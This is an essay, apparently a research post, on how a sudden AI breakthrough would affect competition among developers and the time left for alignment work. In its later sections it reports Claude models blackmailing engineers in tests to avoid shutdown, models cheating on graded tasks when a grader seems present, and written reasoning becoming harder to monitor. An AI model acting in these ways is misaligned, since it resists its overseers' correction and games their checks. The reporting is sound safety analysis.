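Even if *r* is below 1, AI could bring a breakthrough closer through a single lasting increase in the pace of research. The kind of jump Byrnes describes would not require self-improvement. If AI doubled the pace of the search for new methods, the chance of an advance as important as the transformer would, by Lindy's law, reach one in four within 18 months instead of three years. Anthropic's near-doubling measures how fast the company's models improve, not how fast anyone is finding a replacement for them, so it is not evidence that this search has sped up.

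## Would a breakthrough leave a few developers in front, or many?

The next breakthrough, whether people or AI systems find it, could leave fewer leading developers or more. A group that keeps its method secret gains a lead, and some of its rivals may no longer be able to compete. If the method is cheap and publicly known, many more groups can build systems as good as the leader's. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that once the brain-like method he predicts is known and developed, tens of thousands of groups worldwide could use it to train a superintelligence.

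Far fewer developers are in front now. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantial providers of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Many more developers make open-weight models, which anyone can download.

### Secrecy and cost

The number of groups that can use a new method depends largely on how many know about it and how many can afford it.

| | Cheap | Needs a lot of compute |
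|---|---|---|
| **Secret** | One group leads until another finds the method. Example: public-key cryptography at GCHQ | One company leads and few others could follow. Example: OpenAI's reasoning training before September 2024 |
| **Known** | Many groups reach the front. Example: AlexNet | A few rich developers share the front. Example: the transformer |

AlexNet needed only two video-game graphics cards, so other researchers could copy the method as soon as they heard about it. Most of the leading entrants in the ImageNet contest did so within a year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that the cost of training a network to label 93% of ImageNet pictures correctly later fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

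The transformer was just as public, but few could afford to use it at the scale where it worked best. Renting the computers to train GPT-3 would have cost at least $4.6 million. Even a finished model can be too big for most people to run. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. A Mozilla report lists a set-up of at least 64 AI chips for running the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

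OpenAI's reasoning training was both secret and expensive. This protected the company for more than a year, because outsiders didn't know how well the method worked and few developers had a strong enough model to try it on. The cost of a method includes the cost of everything it depends on. DeepSeek could train R1 so cheaply only because it already had V3.

If a method is secret but needs few resources, others can use it as soon as they discover it. GCHQ's method needed little more than mathematics, and outsiders found it within four years. Byrnes's scenario also starts this way, with a small group that has perhaps ten chips and an idea nobody else takes seriously.

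A method's place in the table changes over time. OpenAI's release of o1 revealed that reasoning training worked, and compute gets cheaper every year. A breakthrough may therefore begin with a single leader and end with many capable developers, and the question is how long this takes.

### Who gains when a better method spreads?

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. More developers can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer can reach a higher level with the same money (the performance effect).

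Suppose a skill appears in models trained with 10²⁶ operations. One company can afford a run of that size, a smaller one can afford 10²⁴, and a university group 10²². A method that makes training a hundred times as efficient lets the smaller company train a model with the skill. But the largest company's run now matches one of 10²⁸ operations by the old method, and may produce a new skill. After another hundredfold gain, the university has the original skill, the smaller company has the new one, and the largest company has moved ahead again.

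A gain in efficiency lets more groups do what only the leader could do before, but the leader stays in front. If the gain takes the largest developer past a threshold where a valuable skill appears, that developer may have a temporary monopoly on the skill. The largest developers will usually find dangerous skills first too, and have some time to build defences, but later improvements put those skills within reach of people whom nobody is watching.

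The leader's advantage shrinks as performance on a task nears its limit. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better model added little after that. But in direct contests, even a tiny advantage can matter a lot. A trading firm whose program is slightly faster than its rivals' can take most of the profit.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) draws a different conclusion from similar premises. It argues that "meek" models, those trained with modest resources, will approach the best ones over time because each extra dollar of compute brings less improvement.

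A scaling law shows how both could be right. Suppose error above the floor falls with the 0.1 power of effective compute, and the leader has 100 times as much compute as a follower. If the follower's error is 0.50, the leader's is about 0.32. A method that makes both developers a thousand times as efficient halves their errors, to 0.25 and 0.16. The gap shrinks from 0.18 to 0.09, but the leader's error is still 37% lower. That difference matters little on a nearly solved task, where the follower has caught up, but on a long task where one mistake ruins the result, it can still determine whether the model finishes.

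The simple version of Pilz and colleagues' model assumes that everyone gets a new method at the same time and nobody changes their spending. Both assumptions may make the leader's advantage look too small, because companies keep methods secret and may spend more on training as it gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* explains that the effect on spending depends on whether AI can replace other goods and labour. If it can, companies will spend a larger share of their money on AI as its price falls, but the share could shrink if AI is useful mainly in combination with other things.

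A method can also help large developers more than small ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes innovations that work equally well at every scale from those that help disproportionately when a developer has a lot of compute. For example, a method might multiply the value of 1,000 units of compute by 10 and the value of a million units by 100. Before anyone uses it, a developer with a million units has 1,000 times as much effective compute as one with 1,000 units. Once both use it, the ratio is 10,000. Publishing such a method would let more groups build a good model, but would leave fewer of them close to the front.

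### Do more competitors make the race more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

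A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same level of safety, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is an extra chance *ε* of disaster, which matters only if the team wins. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

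*s* × *e* ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Below 1, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety, because each team still gains as much by taking a shortcut but is less likely to be the one whose shortcut causes a disaster.

The model has two other versions, one in which teams know only their own capability and one in which they know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster in each version when enmity is 0.5. When *μ* is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest. When *μ* is 5, capability matters five times as much.

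| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 5 | Five teams, *μ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, a capable team expects to win anyway and takes full precautions. Only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

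More information about who is ahead also tends to make the race more dangerous, because a team that discovers a close rival has a reason to hurry. The race is safest when nobody knows who is ahead. If everyone's capability is public, the winner's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. When *e* is 0.5, a team that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A team that is at least 0.5 ahead takes every precaution.

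By this logic, a secret breakthrough that puts one team far in front could make the race safer, while a cheap, public method would make it more dangerous. Adding teams also shortens the typical lead. With *μ* at 1, the average gap between the top two teams is a third in a race of two and a sixth in a race of five. With 10,000 teams, near the low end of Byrnes's forecast, the formulas would give a 99.9% chance of disaster in all three versions, even with *μ* at 5.

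That number shouldn't be taken literally. The model assumes that all the groups are equally serious competitors and that only the winner's AI can do harm. It also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a delay. If a breakthrough made earlier alignment research less useful, even a careful leader might not know how to make its AI safe, and the benefit of a long lead would depend on how much the leader could learn in that time.

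A long lead can also make the leader less careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies normally invest in safety because customers avoid dangerous products, courts make companies pay for accidents, and regulators set rules. A sudden leap would weaken the first two incentives. A company years ahead of its rivals could use its system to undermine competitors or seize resources, and would have less reason to care what customers thought. Courts could punish it only if the accident was not catastrophic, the law had kept up with the technology, and someone could enforce the judgment. The paper therefore suggests that checks made in advance, such as international oversight, may work better than penalties afterwards.

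Askell and colleagues accept that a developer with a larger lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. They also doubt that being first is always a big advantage. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and several studies have found that this often outweighs the benefit of going first. If the same is true of AI, developers have less reason to race.

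A lead gives a developer more time to be careful but reduces the outside pressure to use that time well. The outcome depends heavily on the motives of the people who control the breakthrough if it stays secret, and on whether many competing groups can agree to slow down if it becomes public. Such an agreement is harder to reach when any one group can gain by refusing.

### How long do leads last?

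DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 only four months after OpenAI previewed o1, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). By then OpenAI had been ahead in reasoning models for about a year and a half, but for most of that time outsiders could not see that the method worked. The timing suggests that the preview helped rivals, even though OpenAI kept the details private, by showing them which of many ideas was worth their compute.

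Copying o1's method was easier than matching its results. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of test scores, found that R1 did not catch up with o1 on the tasks it examined. Eleven months after o1's preview, no other open-weight model had caught up on those tasks either.

Leads within the current paradigm are shorter. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compared each major open-weight model with the first closed model to score at least as well on a fixed index of tests. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of the analysis, reports a delay of 130 days for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out. The gap widens between releases, and on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind.

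Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla found 4.4 months using the length of tasks models can complete. For cybersecurity alone, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

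How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from May 2026, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more accurate. Researchers also disagree about the trend. The same analysis finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025, but yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek's V3, which came out only a month before R1.

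All these figures compare released models. Companies also have unreleased ones, so a leader's real advantage can be longer than the public gap. The figures also describe rivals who know what approach to follow. A secret method with a hundredfold gain would equal 16 months to two years of ordinary progress, or five to eight times the gap Raschka measured.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers catch up. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Claude models to help build Kimi K3, but that distillation is far from the whole explanation for its success. He gives much of the credit to the model's size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model.

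A company can limit distillation by not releasing its model, though it then gives up the income. Distillation might also fail to copy the most important part of a new paradigm. If a future system's advantage was that it learned new subjects quickly, a model trained on its answers would pick up what the system had already learned, but not necessarily its ability to learn quickly.

People carry knowledge between companies too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* mentions a "Mistral exodus" from FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, when researchers left to start the French company Mistral. Nobody seems to have measured how many months such moves save a rival. They probably matter most for a breakthrough whose main idea is simple, such as a new training method that a researcher can explain in one conversation. Stealing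 a model like Kimi K3, by contrast, requires copying more than a terabyte of data.

Leaks can turn a limited release into a public one. In March 2023, about a week after Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. People who get a leaked model can run it and train it further, but they don't learn everything its developers know about making the next one.

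### Would someone else find it anyway?

A breakthrough also stops being secret when another group makes the same discovery. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. For example, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both developed the theory of natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone almost simultaneously. According to Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?*, the usual interpretation is that once an invention is close to existing knowledge, several people are likely to think of it.

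The sociologist Robert Merton argued that simultaneous discoveries are the normal case. Merton (1963) points out that scientists, historians, lawyers and many others had noticed them repeatedly over the previous 150 years. In Brooke's summary of the argument, when a discovery has only one discoverer, others would usually have made it if the first person hadn't published. Scientists' anxiety about being first is part of the evidence, since they would have little to fear if nobody else was close.

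A list of discoveries that several people made separately can't show how common such discoveries are, because it leaves out those that only one person made. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tried to measure how common they are using more than 40 million journal articles. They looked for separate papers that each displaced the same earlier work, so that later researchers cited the new paper instead. They conclude that breakthroughs tend to have several discoverers. Their method may count some papers that replaced the same work with different ideas, so it is less direct than comparing the discoveries themselves.

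They also found that the number of discoverers varies more than Merton's theory implies. He used a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when there are many independent chances, each of them small. If discoveries have *m* discoverers on average, the share with exactly *k* is:

*m*^*k* × exp(−*m*) ÷ *k*!

With an average of two discoverers per possible discovery, about 59% of possible discoveries have at least two, 27% have one, and 14% have none. Li and colleagues instead found a long tail, in which a few discoveries have very many discoverers. The average is therefore a poor guide to any single breakthrough, which might attract dozens of groups or just one.

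Discoveries made "at about the same time" can be several years apart, which is a long time in AI. How soon a second group succeeds depends on why nobody succeeded earlier. Suppose the whole field has had a 5% chance per year of finding a certain method for decades. If one group finds it and keeps it secret, the others still have about a 5% chance per year, so the expected lead is about 20 years. But if the method has only just become possible, because of new chips or better AI models, the others might have a 50% chance per year, and the expected lead would be about two years. In early 1939, for example, several physicists independently thought of a chain reaction in uranium within about a week, because the news of fission had reached them all at once.

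A recent case in cryptography seems to be of this second kind. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had recently and independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that help secure the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they have existed from the start. Both companies found them while testing unreleased models, which suggests that AI had recently become good enough to find them.

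The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They have not disclosed their methods, the exact dates or the names of the algorithms, so the time between the two discoveries is not public, and the companies may not have found exactly the same weaknesses. The two efforts were also not completely independent, since both drew on the same published research and used models built in broadly similar ways. The two discoveries are still good evidence that a second leading company can be close behind when a discovery comes from a general improvement in AI.

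The companies expect others to make similar discoveries. They warn in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend the research. Both companies appear to be continuing it. The announcement may also help others to look, because they now know there is something to find.

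It also shows that rivals can agree on secrecy when they see a clear danger. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked on a simplified version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. A better way to train AI would be harder to keep secret this way, because each company would want to use it, and the company's products would show that something had changed.

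Whether rivals catch up in time also depends on how fast the leader moves. DeepSeek took four months to release its competitor to o1. If a small team needed two years to take a brain-like method from its first impressive result to superintelligence, others who heard about the result could probably join in, but not if it took a single two-week training run. Byrnes expects one system to pull far ahead of the rest, so most of the tens of thousands of groups he considers capable might never get the chance to compete. But he also thinks researchers are working towards the method in the open, running small experiments and posting their papers and code online. If most of the pieces are public when someone finds the last one, the first group may be only weeks ahead of the next.

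## How much time for alignment work would be lost?

Whether one group or thousands can use a new method, alignment researchers need to finish their work before someone builds superintelligence with it. A breakthrough leaves them less time and can make some of their earlier work useless.

### From a gain in efficiency to lost years

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose it normally grows by a factor of *r* each year, and a discovery suddenly multiplies it by *g*. Everything that depends on effective compute then arrives earlier by:

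ln(*g*) ÷ ln(*r*) years

If effective compute grows tenfold each year, a hundredfold gain from a breakthrough equals two years of ordinary progress.

Growth is probably faster than that now. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used for leading training runs grows fivefold a year. Better software multiplies this growth, but nobody knows by how much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists several estimates of three- to fourfold a year, while Anson Ho of Epoch AI personally guesses tenfold. The table combines fivefold growth in compute with software gains across the range Ho considers 80% likely.

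| Software gain per year | Total growth, *r* | Tenfold jump | Hundredfold jump | Thousandfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10 | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| 3× | 15 | 10 months | 20 months | 31 months |
| 10× | 50 | 7 months | 14 months | 21 months |
| 50× | 250 | 5 months | 10 months | 15 months |

With Ho's guess of tenfold, a hundredfold jump shortens the time for alignment work by 14 months. The loss is smaller when progress is fast, but only because ordinary progress would soon have produced the same gain.

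If training compute grew more slowly, more time for alignment work would be lost to a jump of any given size. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so training runs would eventually use every available chip if they kept growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that a very large data centre takes one to three years to build. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year and software improved threefold a year, 27 months would be lost to a hundredfold jump.

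The formula also assumes that progress returns to its old rate after the jump, but the record of reasoning models is evidence that it may not. Their initial gain was about tenfold on some tests, or seven months of progress at fiftyfold growth a year. But since they appeared, the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models without reasoning training. Over two years that is a difference of 16 points, or more than a year of progress even at the new rate. Some of the difference probably has other causes, and without reasoning models developers would have worked harder on the older kind. Still, a lasting increase in the rate of progress can take away more time for alignment work than the initial jump does.

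*g* may not have a meaningful value for a new paradigm. If a method can do things that a language model couldn't do with any amount of compute, nobody can say how many years of language-model progress it equals. In that case, it's simpler to ask how much time would be left after the breakthrough.

### An example with an unknown date

Suppose superintelligence is *T* years away if nobody makes a breakthrough. A breakthrough has a constant hazard rate *h* and leaves *d* years whenever it comes. If it comes after *t* years, researchers have *t* + *d* years in total. In the last *d* years before *T* it makes no difference, because superintelligence would arrive by then anyway. Averaging over all the possible dates gives:

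expected time = *d* + (1 − exp(−*h*(*T* − *d*))) ÷ *h*

The numbers below are an illustration and not a forecast. They use *T* = 6 and *d* = 1.

| Hazard rate | Expected time | Chance of a breakthrough before year five | Chance of having less than three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 5.5 years | 18% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 4.9 years | 39% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 3.9 years | 71% | 39% |

Lindy's law gives a rate of about 0.1 over the next three years for an advance as important as the transformer. Using that rate here is pessimistic, because the transformer did not leave the world one year from superintelligence.

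At a rate of 0.1, researchers get 4.9 years on average, but this average does not show most of the danger. There is a 61% chance that they get all six years and a 39% chance of a breakthrough before year five. If there is a breakthrough, they get 3.3 years on average, and sometimes little more than one. A project that needs 4.9 years would finish too late about a third of the time.

The value of *d* has only a modest effect on the average. Byrnes thinks his brain-like method would take zero to two years to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence. At a hazard rate of 0.1, the expected time is 4.5 years if *d* is zero and 5.3 years if *d* is two. But *d* matters much more to researchers who have just heard about the breakthrough, because it is all the time they have left.

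A jump within the current paradigm would usually take less time away from alignment work, because it shortens the remaining time by a fixed amount rather than cutting it to a fixed amount. If a hundredfold gain brings superintelligence 14 months closer, a hazard rate of 0.1 gives an expected time until superintelligence of 5.5 years. The average loss is about six months, compared with 13 months in the example where the breakthrough leaves only one year.

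### Research that has to happen in sequence

More staff can't make up for all the lost time, because some research has to wait for earlier results. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers want to double its productivity. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes with today's tools.

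AI research has similar limits. A training run includes calculations that can't start until earlier ones finish. With more chips, a company can run more experiments at once, but it needs better technology, such as faster chips, to shorten each one.

Trammell is writing about AI research in general, but alignment research also has steps that depend on one another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailing engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained two later models on similar scenarios, which nearly eliminated blackmail in one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in situations unlike its training, that model still misbehaved much more often than the models that came after it. The researchers could learn this only after building the model and testing it widely, and they needed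 the result to judge which method to use next.

A simple formula shows the effect of such delays. Suppose a research programme has *S* years of steps that must follow one another and *W* researcher-years of work that people can divide among themselves. With *N* researchers it takes:

*S* + *W* ÷ *N* years

If *S* is 2 and *W* is 100, then 50 researchers need four years and 500 need 2.2 years. A million researchers would still need two years. If a breakthrough leaves only one year, they can't finish, however much money governments offer.

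Researchers disagree about how much of alignment work can be divided among many people. Some think the field has a central unsolved problem, and that many small improvements to today's models won't solve it. Others compare alignment with medicine or computer chess, where many people have improved separate parts and combined the results. If alignment is more like these fields, new staff could recover much of the lost time.

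AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large but limited one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies of one model have similar biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. This could be a serious problem for alignment, because the copies are unlikely to catch a mistake they all make.

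### Which results depend on today's models?

Calendar time also understates the loss if earlier findings don't apply to the new kind of system. Some kinds of alignment training can already carry over to situations quite different from those used in training, but others don't.

Kutasov and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. In trials that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of examples lowered it to about 1%.

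Training the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own achieved the same result with a twenty-eighth as much text. This is a stronger sign that the lesson carries over, because the training contained only conversations, while the tests required the model to act on its own with software tools. The advice training also improved the model's behaviour in a separate, broader audit. Training directly on temptations like those in the tests did not, so the direct training could hide a problem without fixing it.

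OpenAI got a similarly encouraging result with a different method, adding a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 tests. Training on health questions alone made it less likely to deceive people or cheat on tasks in other fields.

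Other results are less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two experiments that trained models to misbehave. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also started giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that taught it to cheat. It cheated on other graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved normally unless the researchers made it look as if a grader would score its answer.

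All these experiments used language models. If researchers can't yet predict how far a lesson will spread within one kind of AI, they have little basis for predicting what will happen in a new kind.

The likely reason for the success at Anthropic makes this more worrying. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned about AI behaviour from human text, including science fiction. When they gave a model new stories about well-behaved AIs, it behaved better in the tests. In their best experiment of this kind, documents about Claude's principles combined with such stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the method works by changing expectations that the model learned from text. A system that learned from its own experience from the start, as Byrnes expects, might have no such expectations.

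The table lists five kinds of alignment work and what each relies on. The last column is a judgement based on how each kind works, because nobody can test the work on a paradigm that does not exist.

| Work | What it relies on | Useful for a system that learns from scratch? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's written reasoning | The model thinks in words | Probably not |
| Training on documents and stories about good conduct | The model learned from human text | Probably not |
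| Inspecting activity inside a network | A network whose internal activity people can interpret | Partly, after much rebuilding |
| Tests that tempt a system to misbehave | Safe ways to observe its behaviour | Mostly |
| The finding that training on a test can hide a failure | Very little about the system's design | Very likely |

Written reasoning is becoming harder to rely on even without a new paradigm. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

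Some laboratories are also moving towards research that should be useful sooner. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside networks, used to focus on a long-term effort to understand them completely. It now gives more weight to work likely to help immediately or within six to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team in 2025. This shift makes sense if today's models lead to superintelligence within a few years, and Anthropic also needs such work to investigate misbehaviour in its current models. But methods built for present models are more likely to become obsolete if the paradigm changes.

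Success in aligning current systems may therefore be weak evidence about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, Evan Hubinger considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a new paradigm will make alignment much harder, with systems far more prone to scheming and deception.

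In the six-year illustration, suppose a breakthrough comes after three years and leaves one more, and 30% of the earlier work still applies. Researchers have had four calendar years, but only 1.9 years of useful research (30% of the first three years, plus the last one). At a hazard rate of 0.1, useful research averages 1.7 years across all the cases with a breakthrough, compared with 3.3 if all the earlier work still applied.

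### Would a developer spend its lead on safety?

A secret breakthrough can leave one developer far ahead of the others, and that developer could recover some of the lost time by slowing down. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models what a pause might achieve. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. If development continues at full speed, it ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work.

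In the model, safety research builds knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. The model's main scenario uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed. If the productivity of safety research is fitted to those judgements, a developer that puts all its compute into that research halves the hazard every 2.9 months. The table shows how much of the hazard would remain for a system of the same capability at that rate, and how much would remain if safety research were half as productive.

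| Time spent only on safety | Hazard left at the fitted productivity | Hazard left at half that productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 38% | 62% |
| 12 months | 6% | 24% |
| 24 months | 0.3% | 6% |

DeepSeek released a rival to o1 four months after OpenAI previewed it. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival country would need about twelve months to catch up if the leading developers stopped advancing.

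Gan also considers a better way a developer could use a year's lead. The developer first does only safety research, then carries out the development it would have done anyway, a year late. By then it has four times as much compute. Capability research that would have taken half its compute now takes an eighth, so it can use the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet its monthly limit on risk.

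These numbers depend on untested assumptions. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can keep the risk below about 1% a month without delaying development by more than a year. The model also assumes that safety knowledge carries over to later systems, which is doubtful after a paradigm change.

Extra time is worth little if safety research makes no progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the danger of advancing to a stronger system from the danger of running existing systems. If researchers learn nothing, slower development only prolongs people's exposure to the existing systems. In the main scenario the paper models, an extra month is worth most when safety research is moderately productive, because extremely productive research would probably have removed most of the danger already.

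A pause would also be expensive. In Gan's year-long plan, customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Few companies could justify that to their investors. The developer would also have to believe its lead was real, since a rival might have made the same discovery in secret.

Companies can always argue that they need to stay in front. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, who objects that the company dropped its promises to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. He also cites its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Dario Amodei replied with a list of costly steps the company had taken, including delaying its Mythos model. The two lists suggest that a leading company may accept some delay but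 is unlikely to promise in advance to give up its lead.

A developer can also do more safety research without slowing down, by taking compute from customers. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) estimates that this could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger was lower. Customers would receive 11.5% less service during the 18 months. The extra research does the most good early on, because knowledge gained then protects people for more of the dangerous period. The pause would reduce the risk more, but a company could shift compute to safety research without letting its rivals catch up.

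### Why the loss might be smaller

AI could help alignment researchers do more in the time they have left. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on a model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting the agents with human ideas did not improve their results.

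All ten problems had public tests that could score a solution. A new paradigm might cause failures that nobody has described yet, and people would have to notice them and work out how to measure them before the agents could quickly search for fixes. A breakthrough may also come when AI is much better at research than it was in these experiments. In the formula for research time, AI help can make *N* very large, but it reduces *S* only if it removes steps or speeds up the experiments.

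A new method could also be easier to align than language models, though Byrnes, who has thought more than most about aligning such a method, expects it to be harder. If intelligence has the simple core that he expects, researchers might understand the algorithm better than they understand a language model with trillions of weights, but they still would not know everything a system would learn from it. A system that had not learned from human text would lack the expectations from science fiction that Kutasov and colleagues blame for much of Claude's misbehaviour. It would also lack what language models learn from text about human values, and that knowledge is one reason some researchers hope a few good examples can teach a model to behave well in general.

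Finally, a year spent studying the new system may be worth more than a year spent on today's models. Gan notes Amodei's view that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Suppose each year of a six-year programme is worth 1.5 times the one before, because researchers work with stronger systems. The last year then provides 37% of the programme's total value, compared with 17% if all years were equal.

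If a breakthrough makes all earlier work useless but leaves researchers one year with a system as strong as the one they would otherwise have studied in year six, they keep that 37%. A change of paradigm would then do less damage than one would expect from the number of lost years. But this holds only if researchers can study the system before it can escape their control, and if its developer gives them a year to do so.

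## What preparation helps when the date cannot be known?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have built their safety plans around gradual progress. That is reasonable if large jumps are rare, but neither company can say when one might come. Some preparations would still help if one did, though most would help with only some kinds of breakthrough.

### What a plan gains by assuming gradual progress

DeepMind's plan relies on an assumption of approximate continuity. Shah and colleagues say this assumption would fail if, for example, a single step led from today's chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They think the developers would then very likely find that they had overlooked some major problem.

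The assumption makes the plan much easier to carry out. Developers can try their methods on each new system and find mistakes before the stakes rise. Those methods also need to handle only the abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, not an arbitrarily capable AI. Developers can leave new risks from superintelligence for later.

The plan can handle surprises that are not too large, frequent or general. After a small surprise, the new system is still within the range that developers prepared for. If surprises are rare, developers have time to repair their methods before the next one. If a surprise affects only one skill, such as chemistry, they can restrict that skill while their other safeguards keep working. Reasoning training was probably tolerable by these standards. The arrival of Byrnes's brain-like method would be a single surprise, but it would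 be far too large and too general.

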